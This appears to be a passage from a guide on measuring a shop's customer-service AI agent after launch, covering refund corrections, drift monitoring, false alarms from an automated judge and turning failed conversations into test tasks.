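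Customer reports are a poor substitute for a pass rate. Anthropic notes that they are sparse, lean towards severe problems and rarely explain what went wrong. Customers also may not report errors in their favour, such as an $80 refund for a $60 kettle.

Later corrections are closer to a real measure. The shop can track the share of refunds that staff reverse or customers dispute within 60 days. It should compare only weeks at least 60 days old, because newer refunds have had less time to be corrected and so look better than they are.

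Google recommends using the same metrics before and after launch, with monitors that grade a sample of live conversations and send an alert when scores drift. Scores can drift because customers' requests have changed. In January, for example, many more people may be returning gifts that somebody else paid for. Google is therefore only partly right to argue that, with the same metrics, a drift points to a problem with the agent and not with the measurement. The shop can rerun its 40 test tasks to help tell whether the agent or the new requests caused the drift. If those scores have held steady, the new requests are the more likely cause.

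A larger share of a judge's flags are also false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 live conversations contain a violation. The shop's judge would flag 40 of them and about 500 clean ones, which suggests a violation rate of 5.4% when the true rate is 0.5%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that wrong flags cause most of the error when violations are rare, and recommends measuring the labelling model's error rates on random samples of the same traffic. Error rates from the 40 test tasks may not hold for live conversations. The teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* that use judges send low-confidence cases to experts and have people check a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

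The shop can turn failed live conversations into test tasks, as it did with complaints. It first has to remove the customer's personal details and decide what the agent should have done, which becomes the expected answer. It can then add the conversation as the forty-first task.
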